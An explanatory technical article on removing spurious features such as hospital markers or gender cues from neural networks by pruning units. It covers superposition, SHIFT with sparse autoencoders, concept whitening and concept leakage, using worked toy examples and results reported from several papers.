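# Training neural networks so that unwanted features can later be removed unit by unit

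## Why removing one unit rarely removes one feature

A neural network turns an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a diagnosis, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Nobody specifies which properties of the image it should use. Training adjusts the connections between the layers until the outputs match the labels in the training data, so the output can come to depend on any property that improves the match, medically relevant or not. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem, mentions pneumonia models that depended on hospital identifiers. This could happen if one hospital treats most of the pneumonia patients in a dataset and prints a small marker in the corner of its images. A network that relies on the marker will score well on those images and badly at other hospitals.

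One proposed way to remove an unwanted feature from a trained network is to find the units that carry it and delete them. This works poorly in ordinary networks because those units usually carry other features as well. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to change the training so that each unit carries only one feature and can be deleted later.

### Units, features and pruning

A *unit* is a removable component of a network: a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons in an image network that all apply the same filter), a latent dimension or axis, or an expert (a sub-network that handles only some of the inputs). A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents and can use. The hospital's marker and a cloudy patch on the lung are both features.

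The cloudy patch is a *core feature* because the task is about it, and it should keep predicting the label wherever the X-ray comes from. The marker is a *spurious feature*, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not where the correlation is absent. According to the survey, this distinction depends on the task rather than the image. If the task were to identify which hospital took the X-ray, the marker would be the core feature. The network gets only images and labels, so it has no access to this distinction. If a crisp printed marker is easier to learn than a faint shadow, or less noisy, training tends to favour the marker.

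*Pruning* a unit means permanently setting its output to a constant, usually zero. *Ablation* does the same thing temporarily, and researchers often use it to find out what a unit contributes.

Now take a network small enough to work through by hand. Let *c* be the core feature, +1 if the lungs show pneumonia and −1 if they don't. Let *s* be the spurious one, +1 if the marker is there and −1 if it isn't. The network's output is 2*c* + *s*, and a positive output means pneumonia. The last layer before the output has two units, and training has happened to mix the features across them:

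u₁ = c + s, u₂ = c − s, output = 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂

Multiplying this out gives 2*c* + *s*, as it should. Pruning u₁ leaves 0.5*c* − 0.5*s*, which removes most of the core feature and keeps the marker with its sign reversed. Pruning u₂ leaves 1.5*c* + 1.5*s*. The marker now has the same weight as the disease, where before it had half as much, so pruning has increased the reliance on the shortcut.

An aligned layer with u₁ = c, u₂ = s and output 2u₁ + u₂ computes the same function. In this layer, though, pruning u₂ removes only the marker and leaves 2c.

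| Patient | Full network | Mixed, u₁ pruned | Mixed, u₂ pruned | Aligned, u₂ pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Healthy, marker | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Healthy, no marker | −3 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

A zero means the network can no longer classify the patient. Pruning u₁ makes it fail on patients whose marker and disease agree, who make up most of the training data, while pruning u₂ makes it fail on those whose marker and disease disagree, whom the repair was meant to help.

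The mixed layer hasn't lost any information. The sum u₁ + u₂ is 2*c*, so changing the output weights from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 1 would remove the marker completely, which deleting units one at a time can't do. But finding those weights requires knowing the mixture or having data in which the marker and the disease don't always occur together.

### Superposition

Units like u₁ and u₂ are *polysemantic*, which means they respond to several unrelated features. A *monosemantic* unit responds to only one. The mixing in the small example was avoidable, because there were enough units for each feature to have its own. Rotating the layer's axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own unit. Concept whitening, a method that gives each labelled concept its own axis, relies on rotations of this kind.

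The problem is probably harder in real networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on synthetic data to compress known features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features and then recover them. When every feature was usually present, the networks kept the most important features and dropped the others. When each feature was rare, networks with a nonlinear final step stored more features than the layer had dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*.

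In one arrangement they found, two features *a* and *b*, neither of them ever negative, share a single unit with opposite signs, so that u = a − b. A later step recovers *a* by keeping only the positive part of u, and *b* by keeping only the negative part. This saves space and works as long as the two seldom occur together. When they do, they interfere with each other by partly cancelling. If *a* is the hospital's marker and *b* is the outline of a pacemaker, pruning the unit removes both. No rotation of the axes can give each feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.

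Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much carries over from their toy networks to real ones. They also argue that examining a unit only makes sense if something in the architecture singles it out, typically a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. They call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. This matters for pruning because, without a privileged basis, a layer's coordinates are an arbitrary choice, and there is no reason to expect any of them to line up with a feature.

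### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

The usual reference for a measured comparison in an ordinary network is an experiment by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model to tell professors from nurses, using Pythia-70M in one run and Gemma-2-2B in the other. The training data included only male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Gender predicts the label perfectly in this set, so the labels don't distinguish the core feature (profession) from the spurious one (gender). They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

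Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on the shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answer for half of the balanced set. *Worst-group accuracy* is more informative. It is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, typically one in which the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. With Pythia, the untreated classifier got 61.9% of professions right overall and 24.4% in its worst group.

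The repair, which Marks and colleagues named SHIFT, uses *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) instead of pruning the model's own neurons. SAEs are separate small networks, which they or other researchers had trained on the activations of the finished language model. An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary much larger than the vector, plus an error term for whatever the dictionary misses. Each direction works like an extra unit that somebody can switch off. Marks and colleagues estimated how much each direction contributed to the classifier's decisions and kept the influential ones, 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. A person then looked at the texts that activated each direction most strongly and judged 55 of the Pythia directions and 43 of the Gemma ones to be unrelated to the profession. The researchers set these to zero. As an optional last step, they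 retrained the readout on the same biased biographies.

Marks, Rager and colleagues wanted to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because hardly any of the neurons were interpretable. In the earlier version of their paper (2024), raters recruited from a group of machine learning researchers scored the most influential neurons for the biography task at 36 out of 100 for interpretability, and the most influential SAE directions at 81.5. The researchers gave neurons an easier test instead, using the labels of the balanced set, which SHIFT does not use, to find the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. They selected as many neurons as they had removed SAE directions and fixed each at its average value.

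| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, readout retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

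All figures are percentages on the balanced set. The gender columns show how many biographies got an answer from the classifier that matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. Removing the same number of random SAE directions changed almost nothing.

For Pythia, removing neurons improved worst-group accuracy about a third as much as SHIFT did. For Gemma, it reduced worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%, and the classifier relied on gender slightly more than before. This is the u₂ case from the worked example on a larger scale. Marks and colleagues similarly attribute the result to the neurons most involved in predicting gender also being useful for predicting profession.

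The comparison isn't perfectly matched, partly because fifty-five neurons may be too few. On a grammar task in the same paper, about 100 SAE directions accounted for most of Pythia's behaviour, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The neuron row also has no retrained counterpart, so the fair comparison is with plain SHIFT, not with the retrained results of 89.0% and 92.9%.

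### What has been found since

The task was easier than it looked because a few words carry most of the gender information in these texts. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, repeats the Pythia experiment but removes only the 10 directions directly after the embedding, where the model has done little more than look up each word. This gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the result of removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. A cruder method, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and then training on the biased set with a readout from an early layer, did better than either, with 93.7% and 89.2%. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence about features that a model computes in deeper layers.

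The first commenter on the post accepts the criticism but notes that the removal was still thorough enough that retraining on biased data did not bring the shortcut back, as it easily could have. Deleting words also requires knowing the shortcut beforehand, whereas a person reading SAE directions might discover one.

Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of the model's internal vectors as a "neuron", whether or not a nonlinear function had acted on it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this made the comparison with SAE features unfair. Each block of a language model has a hidden layer where the nonlinearity acts, followed by a matrix that mixes the results. Earlier work took its neurons from after the mixing. When Arora, Wu and colleagues took them from before it, in the privileged basis, the set of neurons needed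 for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B shrank by a factor of about 100. With a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, they needed only about 200 neurons to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour, which is as compact as the SAE result, and ablating those neurons destroyed the behaviour.

Calling neurons hopeless is therefore too strong, but the new result concerns grammar, and nobody has yet shown that choosing neurons better would fix the biography classifier. A small set of neurons can control one behaviour and also contribute to several others.

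In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested whether removing hidden-layer neurons that contribute to gender stereotypes also damages factual knowledge of gender. They compared sentences in which the gender follows from the meaning of a word ("the woman is nice, isn't she") with sentences in which it follows only from a stereotype ("the nurse is nice, isn't she"). In Llama-3.1-8B, they set to zero the 50 neurons that contributed most to the stereotyped completions. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, as intended, but the probability of the correct answer in the factual sentences also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. This loss of wanted abilities when a unit is removed is called *collateral damage*. A benchmark that contains only stereotype sentences would have missed it and counted the removal as a success.

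### Why a clean-looking unit still needs a removal test

It is tempting to think that the trouble ends once a unit looks monosemantic. Somebody checks the inputs that activate it, sees hospital markers and nothing else, and prunes it. Go back to the small network, and suppose this time that the layer is

u₁ = c + s, u₂ = s, output = 2u₁ − u₂

The output is still 2*c* + *s*. The unit u₂ follows the marker exactly and does not respond to the disease, yet pruning it changes the output to 2*c* + 2*s*. This doubles the marker's influence, because u₂ was offsetting part of the marker's contribution through u₁.

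What activates a unit shows how the input affects it, but the effect of pruning depends on how the unit affects the output and on what the other units contain. Veloso and Schütze found a neuron in another language model, Olmo-7B, that any observer would label as the one for female words. The words it affects most strongly at one end of its range are "she", "her", "herself" and "woman". It is among the important neurons for both sentences about nurses and sentences about sisters, so the label is accurate but doesn't justify deleting the neuron. In experiments on class-selective units, which respond mainly to one category, selectivity has also been a poor guide to how much a network loses when the unit is removed.

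*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs and split the removal test into two requirements. *Completeness* means that a small set of units captures a whole feature, so that nothing of it remains once they are gone. *Isolation* means that different features sit in different sets of units, so that removing one feature spares the others. The unit u₂ above fails on completeness, and the Llama neurons fail on isolation. The benchmark sets units to zero instead of turning them up or down, because pushing hard on two or three units can change a model's behaviour even when the feature is spread over many more. Zeroing removes a feature only if the set includes every unit that carries it.

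SAE directions don't pass automatically either. Training an SAE to use few directions at a time can leave gaps in what each one detects. For example, a direction for words beginning with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary remainder, which other directions have absorbed. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports, occupation by occupation, how ablating features linked to demographic bias affected a language model. Removing the features tied to race lowered the bias for some occupations and raised it for others, including janitors and carpenters, a difference that an average over all occupations would obscure.

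### Three questions for any method

Training a network for removable units means promising in advance that a later cut will be clean. Three questions test the promise.

Training a layer to hold one feature per unit will probably reduce accuracy somewhat. If superposition lets a layer hold more features than it has units, this restriction forces the layer to drop features or grow. SHIFT avoids this problem because it does not change the language model's training, but it requires SAEs, which introduce error terms.

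Evaluating a removal requires measuring both what it removes and what it leaves intact, on data where the core and spurious features disagree. For classifiers, worst-group accuracy captures much of this. Models with many uses also need tests of abilities unrelated to the spurious feature.

Many methods work from *concepts*, which are features that people have named and for which they have labelled examples. Given labelled examples of the hospital's marker, such a method may well produce a unit for it, but a hospital that knew about the marker could also have cropped it out of the images. The most damaging shortcuts are likely to be ones that no one thought to label. A network that learns such a shortcut still has to represent it somewhere, whether in a unit of its own, spread across the leftover units, or inside a unit named for something else.

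## Concept whitening: giving each labelled concept its own axis

Training can reserve part of a network for a feature if there are labelled examples of it. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, do this by replacing one layer of an image network with a layer that aligns each labelled concept with its own axis. They wanted to see what a network has learned at a given depth, not to remove features. But if the hospital's marker had its own axis, pruning that axis should remove the marker without affecting the diagnosis.

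Concept whitening replaces *batch normalisation*, a standard layer in image networks. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the average over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, which helps keep training stable. It handles each channel separately, so two channels that rise and fall together before this step still do so afterwards.

### Whitening

Write the layer's activations as a matrix Z, with one row per channel and one column per sample. Let μ be the average column and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels varies together. Whitening computes

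ψ(Z) = W(Z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Every channel then has mean zero and variance one, as after batch normalisation, and no two channels are correlated.

In the earlier example layer, u₁ = c + s and u₂ = s, so u₂ looks like a perfect marker unit, but pruning it doubles the marker's influence. If the marker and the disease occur independently, the two units have a correlation of about 0.71, which whitening removes and batch normalisation does not. One pair of axes that meets the whitening condition is *c* and *s*, the aligned layer in which pruning the marker unit removes the marker and leaves the disease signal intact. Whitening rules out any second copy of the marker that correlates with the marker's axis, like the one in u₁.

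The axes (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2 also have variance one and no correlation, and apart from the scaling they are the mixed units that made pruning fail in the first worked example. In general, if W whitens the data then so does QᵀW for any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation or reflection of the axes. Whitening alone therefore can't separate the features, so concept whitening needs the labelled examples to find the right rotation.

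### Rotation

For each of *k* concepts, Chen and colleagues collect a set of example images. Column qⱼ of the matrix Q becomes the axis for concept *j*, and training looks for the columns that maximise

Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the examples of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I

The examples of each concept should score as high as possible on that concept's axis, while all the axes stay at right angles to each other. The examples can come from a different dataset than the main task. In the main experiments, the task was to recognise scenes in Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 categories such as "bedroom" and "airfield". The concepts were objects such as "airplane" and "bed", which the researchers cropped from images in another collection, MS COCO.

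The formula covers only *k* axes. The others must be perpendicular to these and to one another, but what they represent is otherwise unconstrained. The 16th layer of ResNet18, one of the networks in the study, has 512 channels, so three concepts leave 509 axes without an assigned meaning.

In an image network, each channel produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly a filter responds at each location. The whitening step treats every location as a separate sample. The rotation step needs one number per image and concept, so Chen and colleagues take the maximum within each small patch of the map and average these maxima.

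They compared the patch method with simpler ones by measuring each axis's purity as an AUC, the chance that a random image of the concept scores higher on the axis than a random image of something else (0.5 is no better than guessing). For "bed" in the 2nd layer, the maximum over the whole map gave 0.589 and the patch method 0.692. In the 16th layer, the plain average gave 0.853 and the patch method 0.906. An average suits early layers, which respond to colours and textures that cover much of an image, but it dilutes the objects that deep layers respond to, because an object usually occupies only one part of the image.

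### Training

Training alternates between two objectives. On ordinary batches, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to classify scenes while Q stays fixed. Running averages keep μ and W up to date during these batches. Every 20 batches, training switches to the concept examples and adjusts only Q.

An ordinary gradient step would leave Q slightly non-orthogonal, and the axes would no longer be at right angles. Chen and colleagues use the Cayley transform instead. If G is the gradient with respect to Q, smoothed over recent updates, and η is the step size, then

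A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Q_new = (I + ½ηA)⁻¹(I − ½ηA)Q

The matrix A is skew-symmetric (transposing it flips its sign), so the product of the two factors in front of Q is orthogonal. Q therefore stays orthogonal whatever the step size η, which is chosen by a search at each update. The whole update usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions, and the researchers saw no significant slowdown.

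Concept whitening can be added to a network that is already trained. Chen and colleagues took networks that others had trained on scenes, replaced one batch-normalisation layer in each with a concept-whitening layer, kept the remaining weights and trained for one more epoch (a single pass through the data).

### What it costs in accuracy

| Network | Original | With concept whitening (average) | Range across layers |
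|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 53.2–53.5 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 | 53.5–54.0 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 54.6–55.3 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 55.5–55.6 |

The figures show the percentage of Places365 images for which the network's first guess was right. Each average covers five runs, with three randomly chosen concepts per run. The researchers replaced only one layer at a time, and the last column shows how the result varied with the layer they replaced.

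The largest average drop in accuracy was 0.6 points, in ResNet18. In that network the drop was largest at the 16th layer, a full point, where the concept axes were also generally purest. Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point. The small gains in the two larger networks may come partly from the extra epoch of training, because they are measured against the networks before the swap.

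Concept whitening has little effect on performance because the new layer discards no information. Both W and Q are invertible, so a linear layer that came next could absorb the inverse into its weights and compute exactly what it computed before. In these networks, however, a nonlinear function usually follows normalisation and acts on each axis separately, so rotating the axes changes its output. The extra epoch allows the weights to adapt to this change. Concept whitening also leaves hundreds of axes unassigned, and these can hold unnamed features. Concept bottleneck models, an older approach, predict a list of named concepts and classify from those predictions alone, so they lose any information missing from the list.

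That freedom both helps and hinders someone who wants to remove a shortcut. The network keeps its accuracy partly because it can keep every shortcut it had, and the training objective does not constrain where an unlabelled shortcut ends up.

Concept whitening can also reduce performance more on medical images. Hou, Xu and Chen, in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, tested the method on Derm7pt, a set of skin images with labels for 12 clinical features such as irregular streaks. A plain network distinguished melanomas from harmless moles with an AUC of 89.5%, and concept whitening reduced this to 86.5%. Accuracy fell less, from 84.5% to 83.9%. Hou and colleagues note that a medical image usually shows several concepts at once and that the labels rarely say where each one is, so nobody can crop out clean examples as Chen and colleagues did with airplanes.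 Their version first estimates which region of the image shows each concept and uses only that region for the alignment. It raised the AUC to 88.6% and accuracy to 84.8%.

Chemists have adapted the layer to graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. In *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023) used known molecular properties as the concepts and found that classification improved on several standard datasets. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the same layer to a family of crystals.

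### How well the axes separate concepts

Chen and colleagues measured separation in a ResNet18 with seven concepts by comparing the directions of the activation vectors in the 16th layer. They divided the average cosine similarity between images of two different concepts by the typical similarity between images of the same concept (the geometric mean of the two concepts' own averages). A ratio near 1 means that, by this measure, airplane images are as similar to bed images as to other airplane images.

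Concept whitening reduced the average ratio from 0.94 in the standard network to 0.35. The average similarity between concepts, measured before the division, fell from about 0.74 to 0.05, which means the concepts were nearly at right angles to each other.

They also trained a network that kept batch normalisation but added a loss that trained the first few channels to classify the seven concepts. Its ratio was 0.85, hardly better than the standard network's. So a channel can be good at detecting a concept while the rest of the layer still represents that concept much as it represents the other concepts. This matters for pruning because the extra loss is the obvious, simpler alternative to whitening.

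In most comparisons across 14 concepts, the whitened axes were also purer, as measured by AUC, than either the best single filter of an ordinary network or directions fitted after training. However, AUC only measures whether the concept's images rank highest. An axis can score well and still carry information about other concepts, which later researchers have measured as leakage.

Purity also depends heavily on depth. For "airplane", the AUC was 0.818 in the 2nd layer and 0.993 in the 16th. The images that scored highest on the 2nd-layer axis mostly showed something white or grey against a blue background. The first two layers can't represent an airplane, so the axis represents the closest feature they can. Pruning it would probably remove blue backgrounds in general, including those behind boats.

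### Which axes the classifier uses

An axis can be pure without affecting the output much. Chen and colleagues measure how much a concept contributes by shuffling the values on its axis among the test images and leaving the other axes alone. The importance of the axis is the loss after shuffling divided by the loss before. A ratio near 1 means that the classifier makes little use of the axis. In the scene task, the importance of the "airplane" axis was high for airfields and near 1 for bedrooms.

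They then used the method to predict whether a skin lesion is malignant, using 9,058 images from the ISIC archive. They chose a patient age under 20 and a lesion at least 10 mm across as the two concepts because the archive had that information. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 71.65% for a standard ResNet18 and 72.26% with concept whitening.

Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening itself helped, because many channels in the standard network were almost copies of one another. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives another reason it might help when there is a shortcut. An example's *margin* is how far the classifier's output lies on the correct side of zero. For a linear classifier on whitened features, finding the widest separation between the classes amounts to minimising the average squared margin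 while keeping every margin at 1 or more. In the X-ray example, the output 2*c* + *s* has a margin of 3 when the marker agrees with the disease and 1 when it doesn't. The output *c* always has a margin of 1, so its average squared margin is lower, and the classifier drops the marker without any pruning. This argument covers linear classifiers on fixed features, but not deep networks that are still learning their features.

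The age axis had an importance score of about 1.0, meaning that the classifier made essentially no use of it. The size axis ranked around the third quartile of the layer's 512 axes. The most important axis, number 76, had no label. The researchers examined the ten images that activated it most, and the regions responsible, and found that it seemed to follow the borders of the lesions. Doctors consider an irregular border a major sign of melanoma, more important than size. The archive had no border labels, and Rudin told Duke Today (2020), the university's news site, that the method had "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset".

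Few results show where an unlabelled feature ends up, as this one may. If the reading of axis 76 is right, a strong unlabelled feature ended up mostly on one free axis, and ranking the axes by importance was enough to find it. This was a core feature, but the same search could find a shortcut. Ten images are weak evidence, though, and without border labels the researchers couldn't check how much of the border information lay on other axes.

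### What happens when someone zeroes an axis

Shuffling is the closest Chen and colleagues come to a removal test. They do not zero an axis in either the paper or its supplement. In slides about the method, they list model editing as a possible use, but their example is a concept bottleneck model.

Pruning a whitened axis sets it to zero, which is its mean, so later layers get no information from it, whereas shuffling gives them values from the wrong images. If a linear output gives the axis weight *w*, zeroing changes the output by w² in mean square and shuffling changes it by 2w². The importance score, which is based on shuffling, can therefore overstate the damage from pruning. It also doesn't measure whether the concept is still represented on other axes, or whether the network has lost the ability to recognise something else.

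Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, do zero whitened axes, though in language models that have already finished training. They whiten the vector that comes out of the last layer and rotate it to line up with directions typical of harmful and harmless answers. They then zero the harmful axes and undo the transformation:

x̃ = W⁻¹Q⁻¹PQW(x − μ) + μ

Here P is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each removed axis and a 1 for every other axis. Whitening and rotation are invertible, so the model can return to its usual coordinates after the removal.

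They judged the result by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Removing the axes should raise perplexity for harmful answers without changing it for harmless ones. In the instruction-tuned Phi-3, removing ten axes raised it from 5.2 to 9.7 for harmful answers and only from 2.3 to 2.6 for harmless ones. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, removing ten axes raised it from 3.9 to 7.9 for harmful answers but also from 5.3 to 7.6 for harmless ones, so the model became much worse at predicting both. In the base version of Gemma 2, removing just two axes raised both figures above 150, so the model could hardly predict ordinary text any more.

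Belo and colleagues also found an axis in a larger Gemma model that represented one topic when its value was positive and another when it was negative. This is the u = a − b arrangement from the toy models of superposition.

The same thing can happen when training sets up the axis in advance. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained tiny networks to compress colours into four or five latent dimensions and reconstruct them. Their training pulls a few labelled examples of red, about 83 out of 96,064, towards the first axis, without whitening. Deleting that axis destroyed the reconstruction of red and of its opposite, cyan. The squared errors were 0.33 for red, about what a random colour would give, and 0.34 for cyan. Reconstruction of five other test colours, including purple and grey, was unharmed.

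The network had been free to use the negative end of the red axis for cyan. Fraser and Wielopolski then added loss terms that push all colours off the axis, strongly at first, so that only the pull on the labelled examples brings red back. In the new network, deleting the axis gave an error of 0.34 for red and no measurable error for cyan. They had also changed the network's size, and they picked the most selective model from 60 runs that varied considerably in selectivity. Still, the results fit their explanation that permanently removing a feature requires an axis other features can't use.

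Concept whitening's objective raises the scores of a concept's own examples on its axis but does not directly penalise anything else that activates that axis. Whitening also requires every axis to have variance one on the training data, so if a concept never occurs in that data, something else must supply the variance on its axis. Chen and colleagues saw this with "umbrella", whose axis responded to tents, and with "bench", whose axis responded to slats and wood textures.

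The correlation between a shortcut and the label is a more basic problem. Suppose that the marker and the disease agree in 90% of the X-rays, a correlation of 0.8, and that the marker is the only labelled concept. If the marker examples come from those same X-rays, the rotation puts exactly *s* on the marker's axis. The other axis has to be uncorrelated with it, so it holds *c* − 0.8*s* (times a constant) instead of *c*. Pruning the marker's axis then turns the output 2*c* + *s* into 2*c* − 1.6*s*, so the marker goes from counting half as much as the disease to counting 80% as much, in the opposite direction.

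Now suppose the marker examples come from a separate set in which half the patients are ill. The whitening still uses the biased X-rays, but the best axis for the marker becomes *s* − 0.8*c*, which is visibly impure, and the other axis is exactly *c*. Pruning the marker's axis leaves 2.8*c*, with no trace of the marker. In this small case, pruning removes the marker completely when its axis is impure, but not when the axis tracks the marker perfectly. Removing it completely again depends on having examples in which the marker and the disease don't go together.

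Chen and colleagues concede that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that naturally occur together, such as airplanes and sky. They suggest grouping related concepts and requiring only that different groups be uncorrelated. The removable unit would then be the whole group, so removing the sky concept would also remove the airplane concept.

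## What a concept axis carries besides its concept

*Leakage* is information in a concept axis beyond the concept the axis is meant to represent. Concept whitening does not penalise it. Removing the axis for the hospital's marker can leave some of the marker behind if it has leaked into other axes, and can also remove information about other features if they have leaked into the marker's axis.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory. A representation is *sufficient* for a concept if it retains all the information about the concept, and *minimal* if it contains only that information. Training on labelled examples pushes an axis towards sufficiency, but pruning the axis without losing other information also requires minimality.

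### Reading any digit from any axis

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested concept whitening on the handwritten digits 1 to 6 from MNIST. They trained a small image network to decide whether a digit is less than 4. The answer depends equally on three concepts: "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3". They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but left out "is a 3". The whitened layer had eight axes, so six had no assigned concept.

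Mahinpei and colleagues then applied three purity checks from the original whitening paper. The axes should become less correlated, the AUC of the aligned axes should rise, and images of different concepts should have a lower cosine similarity. The correlations fell early in training, but in most runs the AUC rose above 0.8 for one of the two concepts and did not improve for the other. The researchers chose a run in which both axes scored above 0.9 and which passed all three checks. This choice favours whitening, and it suits their aim of testing whether a layer can pass the checks and still leak.

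A separate small network, trained to recognise the concepts from a single axis of the whitened layer, could predict any of the three concepts from any of the eight axes with over 95% accuracy. For example, it could predict whether the digit was a 3 from the axis for 1s or from any of the axes with no concept.

The figure is less striking because each digit makes up about a sixth of the images, so always answering "no" to "is it a 3?" would be right about 83% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues also do not report a comparable figure for the network without whitening, so the test does not show whether whitening reduced the leakage.

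The paper gives two explanations for the result. One is that the AUC check captures too little of the axis, because it reduces each image's feature map to one summary value. For example, a 2-by-2 map with a 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere has the same average as one with the 4 in the bottom right, but a later layer can distinguish them. The other is that a filtered image of a 3 probably still looks like a 3, which would explain why a second network can recognise it.

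The other explanation is that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. Suppose some X-rays have a marker in the left corner, the same number have one in the right corner, and the rest have none. One axis records whether there is a marker. Another records its position, with −1 for left, +1 for right and 0 for none. The position averages zero whether or not there is a marker, so the two axes are uncorrelated and both can exist after whitening. If somebody prunes the first axis, a later layer can still detect the marker from the absolute value of the second.

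Mahinpei and colleagues therefore recommend minimising the *mutual information* between axes, which measures any kind of dependence. They add that this may not be enough, because independent axes can each still encode several concepts.

A common objection to tests like this one is that the classifier may not use information that a second network can decode. The objection has some force here because the whitened layer is the test network's last convolutional layer, followed only by pooling, an average over the whole map and a linear readout. The readout gets one number per axis, so it can't use most of the spatial detail available to the second network. In Chen and colleagues' networks, however, further convolutional layers often follow the whitened one and can use the whole map.

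The readout's weights are more direct evidence of which axes the network uses. The axis for 1s had a weight of 0.874 and the axis for 2s a weight of 0.056, even though the two concepts matter equally for the task. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that these weights are therefore a misleading measure of a concept's importance. If the network classifies 2s correctly, it must recognise them mainly through other axes, and pruning the axis for 2s would change very little, though the researchers did not test this.

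Information that the classifier ignores can also matter later if the readout is retrained. SHIFT's best results came from retraining the readout after the removal, and a retrained readout can use any information left in the remaining units.

### Where a missing concept goes

Mahinpei and colleagues ran a second test on a concept bottleneck model. They generated three independent random numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and computed seven inputs from them with nonlinear functions. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to decide whether at least two were positive.

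A network that received only the correct yes-or-no answers for *x* and *y* reached an AUC of 0.875 on the task. A bottleneck model with one unit for *x* and one for *y* reached 0.999, which was possible only if the two units also carried information about *z*. The table shows how well each unit predicted whether *z* was positive, where an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Unit for *x* | Unit for *y* | Third unit |
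|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for all three concepts | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.9995 |
| No label for *z*, two units | 0.75 | 0.74 | none |
| No label for *z*, one spare unit | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

The last row is closest to whitening, which also leaves spare axes for unlabelled features. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that the spare unit does not consistently pick up the missing concept. However, an AUC near 0 means a unit ranks the examples in almost exactly the wrong order, which is as informative as the right order, and training does not fix the sign of an unlabelled unit. If the ± is a standard deviation across runs, the AUC was typically about 0.4 from chance in either direction, so the spare unit may often have tracked *z* quite well.

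When there was a spare unit, the other two units also carried less information about *z*, and their scores came close to those of the fully labelled model, so spare capacity seems to help somewhat. But the spare unit sometimes carried information about *x* or *y* as well, and someone planning to prune it would not know in advance what it held.

Leakage of this kind is possible because the units are continuous while the concepts are yes-or-no. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, built an extreme case by hand with five concepts. Each unit had a value between 0.95 and 1 for "yes" and between 0 and 0.05 for "no". They divided each range into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts. Rounding a unit to yes or no always gives the right answer for its own concept, but its exact value encodes all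 five.

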